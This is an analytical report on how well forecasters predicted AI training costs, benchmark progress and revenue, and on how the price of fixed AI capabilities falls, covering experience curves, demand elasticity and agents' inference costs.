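Hardware forecasts are harder to score because the result depends on how price and speed are measured. The organisers asked for the retail price of a widely used processor. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run at its 16-bit peak for two years delivers about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so the superforecasters were too pessimistic by roughly a factor of three. But no developer gets the peak speed, and Denain and Wu's middle assumptions about rent and actual speed give 4.5 × 10¹⁷. On that measure, the superforecasters were off by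 less than a factor of two and Cotra's 2022 revision was about eight times too high. Cotra had raised the original figure to allow for newer chips, bulk discounts and better utilisation, but the original was more accurate.

The panel forecast algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did. Its halving time of 1.6 years is a 1.54-fold gain per year, compared with Cotra's 1.2 to 1.4, though still well short of Epoch AI's 2.5 for image recognition. However, the panel had an easier question, because it covered only image classifiers and Cotra had slowed the rate to allow for a general system. When Hadshar adjusted the panel's answer by the same amount, the halving time became 2.7 years, which is within Cotra's range.

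### Why the spending forecasts were so low

In their written arguments, participants with low forecasts mostly applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Some argued that the cost of a large run had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that major companies were cutting costs, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. But developers have mostly used these efficiency gains to train better models rather than to spend less.

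Forecasters who gave higher figures started from what a company could afford, as Cotra had. Cotra noted that the leading technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash and could borrow far more, and worked backwards to a $100 billion training run in 2040. This method gave a better forecast for 2025 because it didn't require knowing what anyone had already spent.

Public data on past spending were poor. The naive trend in Epoch AI's 2023 study, which grew 3.1-fold a year from a Google model, gives only about $60 million for the end of 2024. A forecaster who extended the published record would therefore have been several times too low, and the superforecasters' $35 million isn't far below that $60 million. The organisers counted unreleased models, but Hadshar found no sign in the written arguments that the forecasters had allowed for them. Poor data don't explain their forecast for 2050,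 which required spending growth to slow almost at once to under 10% a year.

The timing hurt all the forecasters. Technology shares had fallen sharply in 2022, and Cotra wrote that August that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 now seemed a little less likely. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

When Cotra's model uses the superforecasters' median inputs, the chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2050 drops from a little under half to about 20%, and the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth is the largest cause of the change. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' 90% ranges for spending growth and algorithmic progress don't overlap with the 80% ranges Epoch AI derived from past trends.

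The superforecasters didn't accept Cotra's model. With their inputs it gives about a 35% chance by 2070, but in a survey at the end of the tournament their median for "transformative AI", defined as a year of more than 15% world economic growth, was 3.75% by 2070. They also gave a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100. The experts made the same error by a wider margin, with 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Both groups probably hadn't thought very hard about the numbers, so the long-range medians don't deserve much weight.

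### Benchmark forecasts and overall accuracy

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
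| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Their average across the four was 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

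The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

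Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the whole group improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't beat the trend either, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, for which a trend line is hard to beat. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, found in its own analysis that its AI forecasts comfortably beat naive baselines. Both results depend heavily on which questions and baselines the analysts chose.

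### Later panels and platforms

Metaculus forecasts of training compute were too low. In early 2023 its professional forecasters, drawn from the most accurate 2% of its users, gave a median of 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run by 2025, and the wider public gave 6.6 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times the professionals' forecast and 8 times the public's. The professionals' figures for 2023 and 2025 imply that compute would grow 2.1-fold a year, less than half the measured rate.

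The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, separately collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares those predictions with what happened.

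| Quantity | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
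| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast benchmarks well, with errors in both directions, but forecast revenue badly. The survey's starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, included an OpenAI number from August 2024 and was already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed two- to threefold growth, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the higher figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Errors in revenue forecasts matter for cost forecasts because revenue helps pay for the next training runs.

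LEAP's experts have expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, in one survey wave, they expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But the test set had only 15 problems, so a lucky run could move the score a lot. As a reader pointed out, the best earlier models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

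The forecast of task length is better evidence because METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The panel started from 1.5 hours in April 2026 and expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That one model achieved nearly all the progress the panel had expected over eight months.

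The panel updates its forecasts slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months, the experts' average rating of AI's importance in 2040 rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Most participants (74%) stayed within a point of their earlier answer. The superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts on some questions, including when AI will manage eight-hour tasks (2028, compared with 2030).

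The same ranking has appeared elsewhere over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, expecting within six months what took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated the pace of progress.

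One remedy for slow updating is to ask forecasters more often, but this has been expensive. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems can now answer the same questions in much less time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that these systems had probably matched skilled humans on its own test. It is still unclear how well that skill carries over to less conventional questions, which may well include the cost of future AI models.

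### Questions about the wrong quantity

Some errors came from the questions. A tournament has to ask about quantities that a neutral judge can look up, and these are often not the ones that matter. Cotra had included savings specific to AI, such as doing arithmetic at lower precision, but the organisers asked about retail chip prices, so forecasters had no reason to consider those savings. The organisers asked about image classification because Hernandez and Brown had measured it. One team pointed out that the reference source for that question was rarely updated, so a forecast of no progress could be scored as correct even if the field had advanced.

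LEAP has the same problem with investment. In 2025 its median expert expected private AI investment to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion a year by 2030. By Stanford University's count, private investment grew about 127% in 2025, which would already put it near $300 billion. But private investment excludes what large companies spend on their own research and data centres, so even a perfect forecast of it would be of little use for estimating the cost of frontier models.

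The rules behind a forecasting question can distort the answers. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Many of those who gave low probabilities doubted that AI could do original mathematics, but many also argued that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. The 10% is therefore hard to read as a forecast of capability, because it also reflects the time needed to award the prize.

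### When panels did better than modellers

Modellers who assume faster growth can overshoot. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, included many numerical predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or about 75% in a July 2026 update. The AI Digest group shared much of the scenario's outlook, but its median forecast was close to the actual result on most benchmarks. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of predictions cover different measures.

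Individuals who trust trend lines have sometimes beaten both. Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, which suggests that the biological anchors forecast went wrong more because of its inputs than because of poor judgement. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with correctly putting the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Metaculus's professionals later gave a lower number for 2025. Nardo adds that Kokotajlo's predictions about politics and culture mostly failed, and that these subjects will increasingly determine what happens with AI. Trend lines are little help in predicting whether a government will restrict chips or a lender will stop financing data centres, and on such questions the superforecasters' experience of geopolitics may be worth more than it was on training costs.

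## Experience curves and the falling price of a fixed capability

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended recent data. Engineers and economists have extended trends in the cost of manufactured goods since the 1930s, and researchers have since tested how reliable those trends are. The same method is an awkward fit for the price of a fixed AI capability, mostly because of how companies develop and sell AI, even though that price has fallen fast for several years.

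### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. Wright's law, or the experience curve, puts this into a formula:

unit cost = initial cost × (cumulative output)^−b

Cumulative output is everything the industry has made so far, and b determines the fraction by which unit cost falls each time that total doubles. This fraction, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2^−b. If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, so if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51.

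Researchers also use the name Moore's law for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

unit cost = initial cost × e^(μ × years)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change, about −0.22 for a cost that falls 20% a year. The formula uses time instead of output, so the forecaster doesn't need production data.

The two laws give the same answer whenever output grows at a steady percentage. If cumulative output in the example doubles every year, both predict a cost of about $51 after three years. If production then slows so that cumulative output takes two years to double, Wright's law predicts a cost of $33 after four more years, and Moore's law predicts $21. Under Wright's law, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them. Its purchases have no effect under Moore's law, because cost depends only on time.

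### How well the two laws forecast

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts than the others. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes Wright's law and Moore's law as roughly tied for first place.

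Wright's law and Moore's law forecast about equally well because cumulative output usually grows along a smooth exponential path. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found this pattern when they repeated the comparison on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Wright's law can do much better than Moore's only if production growth fluctuates a lot, which it rarely does. The test also favors Wright's law, because it used the output that producers later achieved, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

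Costs change at very different rates across technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, after inflation. Over roughly the same period, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose two- or threefold, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. New technologies don't necessarily get cheaper. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

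The most useful result for forecasting AI prices is a formula for how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus the average yearly change plus a random shock. A shock is permanent in this model. If a shortage makes a product 30% dearer than expected this year, every later forecast starts from the higher price. The variance of the forecast error, measured in logarithms, is:

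variance = K² × (h + h² ÷ m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The h term comes from new shocks accumulating. The h² ÷ m term comes from a small error in the estimated trend, whose effect on the forecast grows with each year ahead.

Suppose a product costs $100 today and has become 20% cheaper a year on average, with K equal to 0.2 and five past price changes to learn from.

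| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $52 to $123 |
| 5 | $33 | $9 to $113 |
| 10 | $11 | $1 to $92 |

In a ten-year forecast, uncertainty about the slope accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The real forecast bands are wider because a surprise in one year tends to carry over into the next, and Farmer and Lafond adjust their formula for this. The pooled forecast errors of all 53 technologies in their data had about the spread that the adjusted formula predicts. They could therefore estimate, for example, that solar modules had roughly a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

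### The price of a benchmark score

The most detailed study of this kind for AI, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026), tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It measured dollars per question, which includes the cost of the long reasoning that newer models do before they answer.

On average, the price of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter. After a year, it was about 8% of the original price, a 13-fold fall. The yearly fall was 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, according to Roodman and Bye.

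The rate of price decline also varies with the age of the score. When a model first reaches a score, the price of matching it falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the price falls 32% a quarter, or about 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly in between, the total fall over the two years is about 350-fold. A forecaster who extended the opening rate would predict a 5,600-fold fall, and so a price 16 times too low.

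Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology push the price down. This is plausible but hard to test, because developers don't publish what it costs them to serve each model. Real costs could also fall fastest at the start, when engineers have not yet optimised a large new model or trained a small one to match it.

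Averages also hide uneven declines in cost. On FrontierMath, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). Anyone who fitted a line to the flat period would have concluded that costs had stopped falling.

Roodman and Bye report that AI has been getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. These multiples compare logarithmic rates, so "18 times faster" means that AI takes an eighteenth of the time to fall in price by the same percentage. Lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024. At its rate of 13-fold a year, AI gets 100 times cheaper in under two years. The comparison is a bit generous to AI, since the battery series covers 33 years and the AI series has good data only from 2023. TechSpot notes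 that the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973.

### Which model cost 30 cents a question

The study's most often quoted example contains a mistake. Roodman and Bye write that on 31 January 2025 OpenAI released the reasoning model o3, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score just under 18 months later for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. But 31 January is the release date of o3-mini, a smaller model, and o3 went on sale in April. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses a separate dataset of AI prices, lists o3-mini among the models that entered the market in February 2025.

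The date therefore points to o3-mini, although the price fits o3 better. Thirty cents buys about 68,000 output tokens at o3-mini's launch price of $4.40 per million, which is a lot of reasoning for one multiple-choice question, but only 7,500 at o3's launch price of $40. The choice of model affects the rate, because a 725-fold fall is about 80-fold a year if it began in January and at least 160-fold a year if it began in April. Both rates are well above the study's average of 13-fold a year.

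The comparison also depends on which price is used for the cheaper model, Luna. If the $0.0004 per question reflects Luna's 80% price cut, the model cost about $0.002 per question at launch. In that case, the price had fallen about 145-fold by Luna's launch, and a single pricing decision accounts for the remaining factor of five.

That decision may have had a technical basis. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI credited its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with rewriting parts of the software that runs its models so that chips spent less time idle. OpenAI also says that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the price per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. This is OpenAI's figure for its own product, but it is close to Roodman's average.

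### Slower falls in other studies

Gundlach and colleagues, whose separate tracking of open-weight models helps to distinguish price from cost, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market at the time, for April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

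The score is on a stretched scale, where going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. β₂ is the yearly price change with the score held constant, so the regression is Moore's law with a correction for quality. It includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Including every model roughly halved the estimated rate of price decline, perhaps because developers optimise many models for speed or for skills that these benchmarks don't test.

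For open-weight models, they then divided the yearly price fall by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold, and attributed the remaining threefold to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. The algorithmic part is uncertain. For GPQA Diamond, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts it at 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At the low end, algorithms would have contributed little more than hardware.

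Their results also depend strongly on the score. The price of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This may be the same pattern that Roodman found, because the highest scores are also the most recently reached. Gundlach and colleagues suggest another possibility, that strong models benefit more from distillation and mixture of experts.

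Two studies of the whole market found that prices fell much more slowly. Zhu built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, combining 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's capability. In this index, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a fall of about 70% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models.

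| Study | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, with the score held constant | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | List prices on one marketplace, adjusted for quality | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu, 2026 | List prices across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold |

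Much of the gap arises because the studies measure different prices. If ten companies sell models of similar quality for $10 and one cuts its price to $1, the lowest price falls by 90% but the average falls by only 9%. Roodman's figure describes buyers who always switch to the best deal, while Zhu's describes the range of prices on offer. Zhu warns that this can't fully explain the gap, because even the cheapest models in the same dataset fell in price more slowly than other studies report. The studies also cover different periods. Zhu's index barely moved between January and July 2026, and it probably misses Luna's price cut on 30 July.

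Zhu's index measures the price of tokens, but buyers care more about the price of finished tasks. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per task, but the test was weak because it applied token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, to every earlier month and included only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's frontier of cheapest models.

Zhu also found a problem that may affect all of these studies. Six of the benchmarks behind the capability estimates showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. A cheap model trained on those questions looks more capable than it is, which makes capability look cheaper. Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under two of the three statistical treatments Zhu tried, it lowered the estimated yearly price decline by 0.40 to 0.51 in logarithmic terms. That reduction is roughly as large as the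 main estimate itself, which was 0.51.

### Why a standard experience curve fits badly

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only improved manufacturing of a fixed aeroplane design, not new designs. AI companies seldom change the price of an existing model, and instead lower the price of a capability by releasing new models. In Zhang and colleagues' data, closed models changed price in only 4.8% of the months they were on sale. Zhu found that the price of a typical model already on the market fell only about 7% a year. An experience curve for a single model would therefore be almost flat, while a curve across successive models mixes learning with the invention of new products.

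A leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and a year later the model keeps about 4% of that share. Few models stay at the front long enough for forecasters to observe even one yearly change.

The formula also needs a unit of output, and no good one exists. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from GPT-3 and a token from a 2026 reasoning model are hardly the same product. A correct answer at a fixed level of difficulty would be a better unit, but nobody records how many such answers companies sell.

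Even for tokens, no developer has published its total output since its first product. The best public substitute is probably OpenRouter's traffic, which Zhang and colleagues reconstructed from archived web pages. It grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. That is a small slice of the market, though Google's reported token count has grown at least as fast. If cumulative output grew at the same rate, b is the logarithm of the yearly price fall divided by the logarithm of 35:

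| Yearly price fall used | b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman) | 0.72 | 39% |
| 3.3-fold (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.34 | 21% |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu) | 0.14 | 9% |

Solar modules have a learning rate of about 20%. AI's rate could be much higher, about the same or much lower, depending on which price series the forecaster trusts. The AI figures are rough and come from one website's traffic, but a forecaster without access to the companies' own accounts could hardly do better.

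Wright's law and Moore's law fit the past equally well, but their predictions will differ when output growth slows, and output can't grow 35-fold a year for long. If growth slowed to fivefold, Wright's law with Roodman's prices would predict a price fall of about 3.2-fold a year, while Moore's law would still predict 13-fold.

It's also doubtful that AI gets cheaper because companies serve more tokens. Lafond and colleagues cite critics of experience curves who found large improvements in technologies whose production had hardly grown, and others who think that expected sales drive research spending, which then lowers costs. Much of the progress in AI comes from experiments on algorithms and data, so the relevant experience may be cumulative research rather than cumulative sales. On the day GPT-5.6 went on sale, before anyone had bought a token from either model, Artificial Analysis (2026)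 scored Luna at 75 on its index of coding ability and the larger Sol at 80, with Luna costing about 80% less per task. Lower prices also lead people to use more AI, so a curve fitted to prices and output may be measuring customers' response to cheaper AI.

Finally, prices aren't costs, which is a problem for Moore's law as much as Wright's. A launch premium makes the curve start too high and then fall too fast. A price war also makes it fall too fast, but in the middle of the series. For GPQA Diamond scores of 40 to 60%, Gundlach and colleagues saw prices drop suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones, and they suspected competition was the cause. Sales at a loss are worse for a forecaster, because the price can later rise without any change in the technology, and a curve fitted during the subsidy would miss the rise.

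### What a curve fitted in 2023 would have predicted

Almost nobody has tried applying Wright's law to AI, so it can't really have failed there. All the price studies above fit trends over time or compare prices with quality, and none uses cumulative output. The 2022 tournament didn't ask about the price of a fixed capability either. A forecaster in 2023 could still have fitted Moore's law, and that exercise is easy to reconstruct.

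*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, lists GPT-3 at $60 per million input tokens in June 2020. OpenAI still charged $60 in mid-2022, but in March 2023 it began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo, a better model, for $2. The price of GPT-3's level of ability therefore fell 30-fold in about three years. OpenAI also introduced GPT-4 in 2023, at $30 per million input tokens. If the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell at the same rate, it would be $1 in 2026.

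By February 2025 Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beats GPT-4 on most benchmarks, for 10 cents. The cheapest model of any quality in the same dataset, which runs to early 2026, cost 1 cent. GPT-4's level of ability therefore probably cost between 1 and 10 cents in early 2026, a fall of between 300-fold and 3,000-fold.

| Curve available in 2023 | Yearly fall | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
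| Computing hardware alone | 1.4-fold | $11 |
| GPT-3's level of ability since June 2020 | 3.1-fold | $1 |
| GPT-3's level of ability since November 2021 | 13-fold | 1.4 cents |
| Outcome | 7- to 14-fold | 1 to 10 cents |

The third curve starts when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available, the date Roodman and Bye use, and its forecast is about right. The second curve starts 17 months earlier, with the same model at the same price, and its forecast is 70 times higher. A forecaster in 2023 had no strong reason to prefer either date. A forecast based on hardware alone, which is how many people thought about the cost of computing, would have been at least 100 times too high.

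The error formula would have been a useful warning. Taken once a year from mid-2020, the prices are $60, $60, $60 and $2, which is two years of no change and then a 30-fold fall. From these changes, the formula gives a forecast of $1 with a band from about 1 cent to $120, and about a one-in-three chance that the true price falls outside that band. The 2026 price is inside the band or close to its lower edge. A forecast that wide is of little use to a company planning its budget, but it fairly summarized what anyone knew from three price changes.

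More data didn't immediately fix the problem. In 2025 Epoch AI measured price falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, and cautioned that the fastest were recent and might not last. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. If that rate had held for three years after GPT-4's release, the price in 2026 would have been about a twentieth of a cent per million tokens, a twentieth of the price of the cheapest model on the list.

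## Cheaper tokens and total spending on AI

Total spending on AI can rise or fall as a fixed capability gets cheaper, because people use more AI when its price drops. Anyone valuing a chipmaker or an AI developer has to guess whether usage will grow by a larger factor than prices fall.

### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity, ε, stays constant, then:

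quantity is proportional to price^(−ε)

spending = price × quantity, so it is proportional to price^(1 − ε)

A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. The table applies this to a 13-fold fall in price, one year's decline at the rate Roodman and Bye measured.

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 times as many | Down 40% |
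| 1 | 13 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 22 times as many | Up 67% |

A forecaster who is unsure whether the elasticity is 0.8 or 1.2 therefore doesn't know whether spending will rise or fall.

According to Fortune (2026), the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine cut the amount needed for each job. The Jevons paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can raise the total amount used. In AI the resource is computing, and the paradox concerns how much computing people use, not how much they spend on it.

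A price war can reduce AI developers' revenue while raising demand for chips. Suppose the price elasticity of demand for tokens is 0.8 and a developer halves its price. Customers then buy 74% more tokens but spend 13% less in total. If the developer halved the price by accepting a thinner margin, it needs 74% more computing to serve them. If it did so because a better algorithm halved the computing needed per token, it needs 13% less.

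Estimating the elasticity is hard because other things change along with the price. *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, by the corporate card and bill payment company Ramp, reports that its business customers' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold from January 2025 to January 2026. If the price also fell 13-fold, those businesses bought 169 times as many tokens, which implies an elasticity of 2. But many of them moved to newer, more expensive models, so the price they paid fell much less. Models also became much better at programming that year, which would have raised demand at any price.

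*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, found that demand was inelastic overall, with some evidence of the Jevons paradox among very cheap models. The overall result is weak evidence about how customers respond to price, because the expensive models were also better, which could hide that response. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Businesses use the site to compare prices and move simple work to cheaper models (Michigan Public, *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*, 2026). Switching moves use from one model to another, so high elasticity for a single model is little evidence of high elasticity across the whole market.

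Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price on the number of tokens in each request. A 10% price cut appeared to raise that number by about 1% or lower it by about 2%, depending on the statistical method, so they could not establish the direction of the effect.

### Why the hardest tasks can cost more

Many tokens now go to agents, models that work through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. In Zhang and colleagues' data, coding agents' tokens per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. A company whose price per token halved over those months would still have paid more per request.

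Longer tasks need more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, took 289 software and hacking tasks, found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one, and compared that number with the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports this relationship:

tokens needed are proportional to (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

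A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These are best read as loose illustrations because they rise faster than the formula allows. Under the formula, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

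These quantities of tokens are still fairly cheap. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Ramp found that businesses paid an average of $1 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. At that price, 30 million tokens cost $30, not counting failed attempts.

Lower token prices for the best models could offset growth in token use, but those prices haven't fallen reliably. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years and the price of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices show almost no trend. Reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models, explain the difference.

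AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or grows about sixfold a year. By its formula, the hardest task they can complete then needs 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. If the price per token of flagship models stays constant, the cost of that task also grows roughly 3.5 to 6 times a year. Paying a person to do it would cost about six times as much each year, so the agent doesn't get more expensive relative to a human.

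Buyers often have good reason to use an expensive model. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analysis for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 finishes a typical business task for about $2.56. The model's list price is near the top of the market, but Rolfes considers it the best value at a fixed standard of quality. Gundlach and colleagues note that much recent benchmark progress was possible only with more expensive models.

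### Whether high inference costs last

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference costs will be a lasting burden. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he estimated agents' "hourly" cost, meaning the cost of running an agent on a task divided by the hours a person would need for it. He based the estimates on a METR chart that plots spending against the length of task each model can complete half the time. Each model's curve eventually flattens, so the last gains in task length are very expensive.

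| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models that could do longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and suggested that practical use of agents will fall further behind METR's trend in task length.

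The evidence is rather weak. Ord noted that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from the prices of o1, an older and expensive model, and that the true figures could be several times lower. Most of the pattern disappears without OpenAI's models. The method also divides the agent's spending limit per task by the length of task it can complete half the time. GPT-5 needed a limit of about $240 to reach two hours, but a typical two-hour task could have cost less, because the high limit may have mattered only for a few much longer tasks.

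This choice matters in AISI's results. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The limit rose 20-fold and the task length only sevenfold, so Ord's method would give a rising hourly cost. But the fewest tokens needed to solve a task grew no faster than the task's length, so the hourly cost may be flat or falling even though the total cost per task is clearly rising.

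Ord also argued that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of those outputs recurs with every use. Part of Ord's evidence was a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the second gain is roughly half the first, Ord estimated that matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 (100²) times more reinforcement learning. Developers would then rely on inference, and its cost would persist.

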